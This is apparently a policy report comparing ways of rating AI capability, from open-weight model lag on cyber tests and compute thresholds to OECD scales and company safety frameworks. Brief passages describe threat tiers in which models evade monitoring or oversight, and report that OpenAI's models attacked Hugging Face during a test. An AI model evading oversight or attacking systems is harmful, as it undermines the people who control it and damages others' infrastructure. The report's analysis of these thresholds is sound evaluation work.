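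UK AISI tested cyber capabilities in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The institute also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full capability, so the actual lag may be slightly shorter.

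Later estimates of the lag don't show a steady decline. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, instead compared models on one fixed version of a general index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he found that most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

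| Estimate | Date | What the researchers compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | December 2025 | General benchmarks | 4 |
| UK AISI | December 2025 | Length of tasks completed | Up to 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and a simulated network | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
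| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | General index | 2–6 |

The choice of tests explains some of the differences. Developers can tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that run open-weight models for the private tests run them badly.

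An average lag can also hide sudden jumps. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI asked models to develop attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced that only two of the models it had tried on the same benchmark, both American, had outperformed GLM-5.3. A lag of about six months is a reasonable starting point for planning, but the next model may arrive sooner.

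### The price of a fixed capability

A capability also becomes more widely available as its price falls. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) to about $0.40 in the three years to July 2026. This is a 50-fold decline, or about 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

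The price of a task depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens the task takes. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. If tokens become 50 times cheaper but a task takes ten times as many, the task becomes only five times cheaper.

In UK AISI's cyber tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

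| Models compared | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Average cost of a task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times cheaper) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times cheaper) |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times cheaper) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times cheaper) |

In the first pair, the price per task fell less than the price per token. The opposite happened in the second pair, so the difference can go either way over a few months. The comparison is also imprecise because the costs come from different kinds of tests and are based on advertised prices.

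Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If a run costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $500 on average. But one success in ten test runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%, so an attacker's cost per success could be far higher or lower than $500.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws use another hardware measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training too. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

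Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, whereas capability evaluations need a working model. Very large training runs also need so many chips that they are hard to hide. The thresholds therefore apply to the most expensive projects early and spare small developers much of the paperwork. They determine who must look for dangerous capabilities, but they don't show whether a model has them. EU regulators can also designate a model below the threshold if they have other evidence that it is powerful enough.

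Epoch AI's data show how loosely training compute tracks capability:

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI score | Above the EU line | Above California's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

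The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because their developers haven't published them. The last three models' scores are well within the margin of error of each other. Yet Grok 4 used roughly 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and is above both lines, while Kimi K2.5 is below both. Kimi K2.5 also scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute.

Better training methods and data produce the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose they cut the compute needed by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ in the third. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it would cover many more models, including harmless ones.

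Computation at run time weakens the thresholds further. A user can let a model reason for longer or try the same task again and again, and neither changes its training compute. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give 90%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model may keep making the same mistake or defenders may notice the first attack. Still, inexpensive retries can make a model more useful to an attacker than expected from its training compute.

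Training compute has the same limitation as a TRL. It measures the work of making the first copy, so it stays the same whether the developer keeps that copy private or publishes it.

### A separate rating for availability

Assessors can fix this by rating availability separately from capability. An illustrative scale could have five levels:

| Level | Who can use the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff |
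| 2 | Selected outside partners |
| 3 | The public, through a service that the developer controls |
| 4 | Anyone with the weights and data-centre chips, owned or rented |
| 5 | Anyone with the weights and an ordinary computer |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 show why the second rating is useful. They performed about equally on UK AISI's short cyber tasks at all four levels of difficulty. These tasks are laboratory exercises, so the results support TRL 4 for both models.

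| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Readiness for short cyber tasks | TRL 4 | TRL 4 |
| Availability | 3 | 4 |
| Can the developer ban a user? | Yes | Only from its own service |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | No |

Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 have the same readiness rating for short tasks, but the rating doesn't reflect whether access can be revoked. If Anthropic bans a criminal from using Opus 4.6, that person can do the same tasks with GLM-5.2, which nobody can take away. The equal rating applies only to these tasks, since Opus 4.6 got further in the simulated network attack.

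Open-weight models may also receive less official scrutiny than closed ones. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a voluntary White House programme reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently no open ones.

An availability rating needs a date because it can change while the model stays the same. GLM-5.3 went from level 2 to level 4 within weeks. If a thief published a closed model's weights, that model could move to level 4 in a day.

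High availability helps defenders too. When OpenAI's models attacked it, Hugging Face first asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT, it then defended itself with one of Z.ai's open-weight models. The availability level therefore measures who can use a capability, not whether wider access does more harm than good.

Availability also affects what a developer should do when its own model crosses a threshold. If equally capable models are already public, restricting access to one more may achieve little. Painter describes an early proposal under which a developer that considers the existing risk intolerable, but thinks stopping would make it worse, could continue but would have to alert the authorities and call for government action. Commercial pressure gives a company reason to claim that dangerous models are already widely available. Independent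 availability ratings would let outsiders check that claim.

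## How the levels of a capability scale are defined and assigned

Capability levels are harder to define than availability levels, which are easy because anyone can check who can use a model. The makers of a capability scale have to choose a capability, decide how many levels to have and describe each one. They also give each level an anchor, an observable fact that fixes its meaning, such as a human skill or a test score. They then need a rule for turning evidence into a rating.

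The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went through all these steps for its AI Capability Indicators. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, released in June 2025, presents nine five-level scales that compare AI with people. The OECD intends them to help governments plan for changes in work and education. None of the levels is a danger threshold, but anyone who builds a scale for dangerous capabilities faces the same choices.

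### Choosing the capability and the number of levels

Economists who study automation often work from lists of tasks. A modern economy has thousands of tasks, though, and most of them require several abilities at once. The OECD chose nine human abilities instead:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes judging one's own knowledge
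- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation, or handling objects
- robotic intelligence

The OECD considers its indicators too broad for evaluating specific AI applications, so they can't show whether a model could help with a particular step of a crime.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. They chose five levels mainly so that people outside the field could follow AI's progress. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

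The OECD rated AI as of November 2024 at level 3 in four abilities (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 in the other five. The ratings fall in a narrow range partly because the experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is halfway to human ability.

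Each rating also reflects the best kind of system for that ability, so the nine ratings do not describe any single system. Creativity is rated 3 because of programs such as AlphaZero, which finds surprising strategies in board games, while language models typically reach only 2. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* places programs that follow explicit logical rules at level 2 in problem solving and language models at level 1. Using the nine ratings as a chatbot's profile would therefore overrate it in both creativity and problem solving.

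### The vision scale, level by level

The vision scale, as set out by the OECD, shows what the written descriptions look like:

| Level | What the system can do | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, almost perfectly, in a tightly controlled setting | Most industrial uses |
| 2 | A specialised task despite some changes in lighting, camera position or the objects in view | Face detection |
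| 3 | More than one subtask, with several types of image and variations that its designers expected | The vision system of an advanced self-driving car |
| 4 | Many tasks at close to human level, despite large variations, while improving through feedback | A robot that helps in a kitchen |
| 5 | Everything that human vision can do, including learning to recognise new objects | Understanding any scene in real time |

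Higher levels require a wider range of images, more tolerance for change, more tasks and a greater ability to learn, but a real system may improve in only one of these. The wording also leaves room for disagreement. Level 3 requires a system to handle "some variation" in lighting and level 4 requires it to handle "significant variations", so assessors have to decide where one becomes the other.

An example can contradict the level description it is meant to clarify. On the metacognition scale, level 5 involves long-term tasks with complex trade-offs, which may require the system to delegate work or improve itself. But the example is an assistant that has to find a file named something like "eclipse" and email it to Jason. An assessor who goes by the example could award level 5 much sooner than one who goes by the description.

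### Three kinds of anchor

Level 5 on the vision scale has a human anchor, since the system must see as well as a person. Scale makers can also anchor a level to a test score or to an outcome in the world. A hypothetical scale for translating medical leaflets could use any of the three:

| Anchor | What a level might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill | Translating as well as a qualified medical translator | Translators differ, and a model's strengths don't match theirs |
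| Test score | Scoring 90 out of 100 on a standard set of leaflets | The score may not carry over to other leaflets |
| Outcome in the world | A year of use in hospitals with no rise in medication errors | The evidence comes late and depends on much besides the translations |

The OECD favours defining levels by comparison with humans because human abilities change little over time, so the levels keep their meaning as AI improves. But scale makers have to specify which humans they mean. Some of the OECD's scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

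Human anchors can also suggest skills that a model doesn't have. A person who solves hard mathematical problems can almost certainly do many easier things, but a model that solves the same problems may fail at those easier things. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) warns that success on tests of human cognitive skills may not translate into success at practical tasks. Until researchers have checked whether it does, such scores are hard for policymakers to interpret.

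Test scores are more precise and easier to reproduce, but their meaning is often unclear. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.893 on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, but the OECD notes that nobody really knows which human abilities this score represents. Researchers also make standard language tests harder as AI improves, so the same test may belong at a different level a few years later.

Real-world outcomes are closest to what governments care about, but Morris and colleagues point out that measures based on how deployed models are used always lag behind what the models can do, and that the economic value of a task varies with time and place. For dangerous capabilities, a level defined by outcomes, like TRL 9, would be reached too late to serve as a warning. A lack of attacks may also mean only that few people have tried or that defences are good.

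Some scales define a level by an existing model, and these can go out of date quickly. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, written for a report on cybersecurity, has three levels for broad skills: GPT-4, "agentic AI" that can reliably pursue long tasks in messy surroundings, and AI as capable as a typical human expert. In late 2024, the best models fitted the first level. By May 2025, the institute had added a note that newer models, such as o3 and Claude 4, were moving beyond GPT-4 but were not yet agentic by its definition, which left them between the first two levels.

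### Matching evidence to levels

The vision scale is based on judgments of both applications and component skills. Researchers rated the level of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, only three were at level 4, and none was at level 5. The researchers also divided vision into 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, and rated each using their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers.

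In both sets of judgements, the highest level of robust performance was 3. The two sets are not fully independent, because the same authors chose the applications, wrote the levels and supplied some of the ratings. The authors also favoured applications that already worked fairly reliably, so the sample doesn't show how good a typical vision program is.

Other scales used different evidence:

- **Language:** The authors sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field. They matched tasks to levels by difficulty, from keyword search at level 1 to essay scoring at level 3 and structured reasoning at level 5.
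- **Problem solving:** The authors identified five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, along with human tests that researchers could adapt for AI.
- **Knowledge, learning and memory:** The authors examined how systems are designed and worked out what kinds of information they could store, retrieve and learn.
- **Social interaction and creativity:** Few suitable tests existed, so the authors relied mainly on examples of existing systems.

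A level 3 rating in language looks the same as one in creativity, but the two are based on very different amounts of testing.

### When a system meets only part of a level

The OECD gives two versions of its rule for assigning a level. In its methods chapter, it writes that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. In its overview of the ratings, it requires only "most aspects", provided the system shows them consistently and reliably.

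The difference between the rules changes the rating for language by a whole level. The best language models of 2024 had most of the abilities described at level 3, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't keep learning after training. The experts considered them borderline and gave them a 3. Under the stricter rule, which is close to the one for TRLs, they would have stayed at 2.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. GPT-4o was at level 2 for social interaction, partly because it had no body and no sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2, but it had a body and was worse at solving social problems. A scale for dangerous capabilities should count only what the threat model requires. Someone rating the danger of online scams, for example, should ignore the missing body, since a scammer who works by text message doesn't need one.

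### What reviewers criticised and what has changed since

The OECD released the indicators as a beta version and published the limitations that came up in the review. The abilities overlap, the scales don't properly cover groups of AI systems that work together, and the human baseline differs from scale to scale. The OECD also wants more consistent benchmarks and a regular process for updates. It accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings or how it divided the levels.

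Levels on different scales are hard to compare. For example, the knowledge scale places solving hallucination, where language models make up facts, at level 5. The metacognition scale places a closely related ability, critically evaluating one's own knowledge, at level 3. The same improvement could therefore count as a middling achievement on one scale and as full human ability on another. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these levels.

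In November 2025 the OECD published a technical report describing all nine scales in detail, along with its response to the early feedback. According to the OECD, the report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which was not in the beta version.

The ratings are old. The experts considered an early version of o1 still too brittle for a higher level in problem solving, and *From PISA to AI* deferred o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to the next edition, due in early 2026. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission's Futurium website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. But as of June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ratings.

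The OECD (2026) uses the scales in *The OECD AI exposure measure* to compare AI's capabilities with what different occupations require and calculate a "capability gap" for each. The gap is smallest for routine office work and largest for work that needs judgement, responsibility and an understanding of people. If such an index subtracts one level from another, it assumes that all steps between levels are the same size, which ordinal levels don't justify.

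### Levels of AGI

Some scales use percentiles of human performance as reference points. *Levels of AGI*, a proposal by Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and generality. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

The lowest level for AI, "emerging", means performing about as well as an unskilled person. The next three levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level is superhuman. The proposal rates narrow systems, made for a limited set of tasks, separately from general ones. A chess program can be rated superhuman as a narrow system, for example, while the proposal rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging general systems.

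This scheme rates skill and breadth separately, as the Joint Research Centre's charts do with readiness and breadth. Percentiles are more exact than phrases such as "significant variations", as long as a suitable group of people has taken the same test.

The OECD objects that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure. At the top level, a general system must outperform "100% of humans" across all tasks, so testers would need a complete list of tasks and human results for each. The steps between levels are also unequal. If skill at a task follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the 50th, and the 99th is about 1.0 above the 90th.

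### Rating the questions instead of the model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a method called ADeLe, which starts by rating test questions on 18 scales. Each scale measures one kind of demand that a question can make, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Written instructions define the levels of each scale. People can apply these instructions, but a language model can apply them to thousands of questions.

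Suppose a question that asks for the right dose of a drug, given a long patient record, is rated 4 for reading, 3 for medical knowledge and 1 for arithmetic. A wrong answer to this question alone doesn't show which demand was too high for the model. If the model also fails other questions with long texts, but correctly answers short ones that need just as much medical knowledge, the problem is likely reading. ADeLe uses results on many such questions to derive a separate ability level for each demand.

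ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, and a question's demands stay the same when models improve. An ordinary test score stops being useful once all the best models get nearly everything right, but researchers can add harder questions to ADeLe without changing what the existing levels mean. The OECD's metacognition scale also describes tasks, and its developers tried it out by estimating the demands of individual questions in three existing benchmarks.

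ADeLe's ability levels depend on accurate question ratings. Language models can be erratic raters, as the tests of RAIL showed, and any rating errors will carry over into the ability levels of every system tested.

### From success rates to a level

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* uses a simpler rule, with a single scale of difficulty. Irregular, the company behind the paper, tests the security of AI systems. It groups its tasks by difficulty, has the model try each task several times and plots the success rate for each group. The curve usually falls from near 100% for the easiest tasks to near zero for the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

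In the illustration below, model A succeeds in 98% of attempts at the easiest tasks and 1% at the hardest.

| | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Level with a 10% cut | Level with a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 45% | 12% | 1% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Model B | 100% | 95% | 70% | 5% | 0% | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Irregular doesn't specify how to draw the curve between two groups, but a straight line is the simplest choice. If *d* is the last difficulty at which the success rate is still above the cut *c*, and *s* stands for the success rate at each difficulty, then

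level = *d* + (*s*₍d₎ − *c*) / (*s*₍d₎ − *s*₍d+1₎).

For model A and a 10% cut, this gives 4 + (12 − 10)/(12 − 1), or about 4.2. With a 50% cut, it gives 2 + (80 − 50)/(80 − 45), or about 2.9.

The success rate a model must reach on a task can determine which model ranks higher. For example, model A might lead at a 10% cutoff because it sometimes solves difficult tasks, while model B leads at 50% because it is more reliable on tasks of medium difficulty. A low cutoff makes sense if an attacker can easily retry many times, and a high one makes sense if a failure would have serious consequences or alert the defenders.

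The digit after the decimal point has little meaning, because the straight line assumes equal steps in difficulty and the group numbers may show only the order of difficulty. If the testers renumber the hardest group from 5 to 10, model A's level with a 10% cut rises from 4.2 to 5.1, even though its results are the same. It is safer to report that the curve crosses 10% between the fourth and fifth groups.

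Small samples also make levels less reliable. If model A's 12% comes from three successes in 25 attempts, one fewer success would lower the rate to 8% and the level from 4.2 to 3.9. A developer that rounds levels down would then report a 3 instead of a 4.

The method also needs a good ranking of task difficulty. If testers rank tasks by how hard people find them, a model may do better on "harder" tasks than on "easier" ones. The curve could then cross the cut more than once and yield several levels. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information, but says many practical decisions need one. It compares the levels for several capabilities with the requirements of a threat model.

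### Uneven ability profiles

Morris and colleagues call a model "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the human pattern. To show this, they compare its result on each task with the results of a group of people:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / standard deviation of the human scores.

A *z* of 0 means the model equals the human average, and a *z* of 2 means it is two standard deviations above that average. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting *z* to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The model's *z* values make up its jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index.

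One worked example uses two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (*z* = 1.99). On the puzzles, it was about one standard deviation below the human average.

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
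|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than people at one task and clearly worse at the other, but its average of 0.49 shows only a slight overall advantage. The newer model is stronger at both and less jagged, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration. Two tasks are too few for a useful profile, and the human baseline is experts for mathematics but the general population for the puzzles.

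Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the index from one model to the next could be an early sign of safety problems. But the index measures only how uneven a model's performance is across tasks, so a model that is equally bad at every task has an index of 0, as does one that reaches the cap of 3 on all of them.

The index also can't distinguish an isolated strength from an isolated weakness. Suppose one model has *z* values of 0, 0, 0 and 3 on four tasks, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 0. Both have an index of 1.3, although the first is exceptional at one task and the second at three. If only the fourth task is dangerous, the first model is the more worrying, but an assessor can see that only in the profile.

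## The capability levels in AI developers' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is a published set of rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what the company must do about it. METR has counted twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Their scales are much shorter than the research scales, often with only one or two levels for each kind of harm, because each level is meant to trigger a decision.

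Most frameworks have the same parts: a domain of harm, a written threshold, tests to detect when a model is approaching it, someone who decides whether the model has reached it, and safeguards that follow from that decision. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
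| Domains | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Warning tests | Frequent automated tests, with occasional deeper studies | "Early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds |
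| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The "appropriate governance function" |
| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical | Protection of the weights and safeguards on use, with a written safety argument at a Critical level |

OpenAI tracks a domain only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the harm must be measurable, a danger that nobody can test properly gets no High or Critical threshold, however serious it may be. For example, OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research area. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear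 weapons development outside a classified setting.

### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) used four levels, from low to critical, and called its estimates of where they lay "speculative". Each model received one rating without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Low and medium had the same consequences, so OpenAI could later delete both without changing any decision.

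Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI also no longer rates a model a second time with its safeguards on. It now writes one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical commentary on the revision, welcomes this change. A safeguarded model scores lower on tests when it refuses requests, but a user who gets around the refusals can still use its full capability.

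The definitions moved as well. These are the ones for biology, in shortened form:

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps experts create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one | Helps people with basic training create a known threat |
| Critical | Helps anyone create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or automates the whole process | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or automates the whole process |

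Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new but weak pathogen, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic new threats. The 2025 definitions of High and Critical do not include this ability. The revision also made Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity. Under the old version, a model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while under the new one it has to do so only in many well-protected critical systems. A "High" or "Critical" rating should therefore be reported with its date, as should an availability rating.

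The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical, but required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified some. A company could therefore write the standard when it already has a model it wants to release. OpenAI did tighten its controls while developing Astra, the first model it designated Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

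### Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these levels to the threats that call for its strictest measures. On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels below them for harm that is "significant but not severe", though the glossary gives no figures for either word.

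Two of the four domains have a tracked level, while the other two, cyberattacks and manipulation, have only a critical level. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant attack. The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to notice details of its own situation and evade basic oversight. All the critical levels are called "level 1", and there is no level 2.

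The alert thresholds deal with the time between tests. Google DeepMind sets them slightly below each critical level, so that a model cannot pass from safe to critical before anyone looks again. Suppose a score of 80 on some test would indicate a critical level, models gain three points a month, and four months pass between assessments. The alert should then be no higher than

80 − (3 × 4) = 68.

If progress speeds up to six points a month, an alert at 68 gives only two months' warning. The framework allows Google DeepMind to respond by testing every two months or by lowering the alert to 56. The company may also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still appears far from the critical level. The framework gives no values for its alerts, so outsiders cannot check whether a change was justified.

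Each critical level has a recommended security level for the model weights, based on RAND's scale. The three misuse domains get "2+", which Google DeepMind created by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level. Models that substantially speed up AI research get level 3, and models that can replace any team of Google's AI capability researchers at a similar cost get level 4.

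These security recommendations weigh danger against cost. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences and society's ability to adapt make the cost of stronger security hard to justify. The recommended security level therefore isn't a direct measure of how dangerous a capability is.

For misuse, Google DeepMind requires adequate safeguards on use only before it gives outsiders access. For misalignment and AI research, it also requires them for risky uses inside the company, such as building its security infrastructure. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test, which shows why internal use matters.

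*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, describes the tracked levels and the higher security standard as improvements. It finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement and that the new governance section is thin. That section is one paragraph long and doesn't name the people or committees who decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic, Meta and companies without cyber thresholds

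Anthropic's best-known levels, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describe safeguards rather than models. The company named them after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level is a set of security and deployment measures. In version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, separate capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. Readers can therefore learn from an "ASL-3" label how a model is protected, but not exactly what it can do.

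Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now judges models against two thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In biology, OpenAI also separates its High level from its Critical level largely by whether the threat is known or new.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do, but Meta starts with outcomes and threat scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-protected network or large-scale fraud.

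Meta's approach keeps attention on the harm, but whether a model reaches the threshold depends on more than the model. If companies improve their defences against fraud, a model that would have enabled the scenario last year may no longer do so, even with the same abilities. If criminals get better tools to use with it, a model that could not have enabled the scenario before may now do so. Models therefore need to be reassessed against an outcome-based threshold when conditions like these change, while a capability threshold mainly requires reassessment when the model or its tools change.

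Other companies had no cyber threshold when Jackson and colleagues wrote. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" and planned to add thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a level. If one of these companies issues no warning, readers can infer little about its models, because it has set no level for them to cross.

The companies' anchors differ most for AI research. Google DeepMind bases its first level on an outcome, which is that people have used the model to make AI development substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI's Critical level has two alternative criteria. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which could serve as a warning. The other is a jump as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. This second criterion can be observed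 only after the acceleration is well under way.

### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's code of practice asks developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI uses three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has not yet defined tiers for manipulation, which it considers easier to handle by monitoring use than by testing models before release.

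For weapons, a model in tier 1 of the EU scale offers little more than a search engine or gives experts minor help. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical in biology almost word for word, and the cyber tiers follow the same pattern. The scale therefore has a bottom level like the ones OpenAI deleted from its own framework. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity is at tier 3, the top of the scale, so the code's rule would require OpenAI to add a fourth tier.

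However, the two OpenAI documents define severe harm very differently. The regulatory document counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the company's own framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The financial limits differ by a factor of at least a hundred, but the capability thresholds are almost the same, so at least one set of thresholds can't have been derived closely from the size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

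The loss-of-control tiers combine ability with behaviour. A tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. A model might well meet the first condition but not the second, and the document has no rule for that case. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI self-improvement.

### How OpenAI reached a precautionary rating in biology

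In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and operate software by itself. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's decision started from its threat model, a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. The conclusive test would be to give such people the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can do this responsibly. OpenAI therefore relies on proxies, such as questions about laboratory procedures that go wrong. Before testing, it sets the level of performance that would indicate the model may have crossed the threshold.

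As with the cyber tests, a high score doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore also considers advice from specialists, more expensive tests by outside organisations, and attempts by human experts to obtain dangerous help from the model. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

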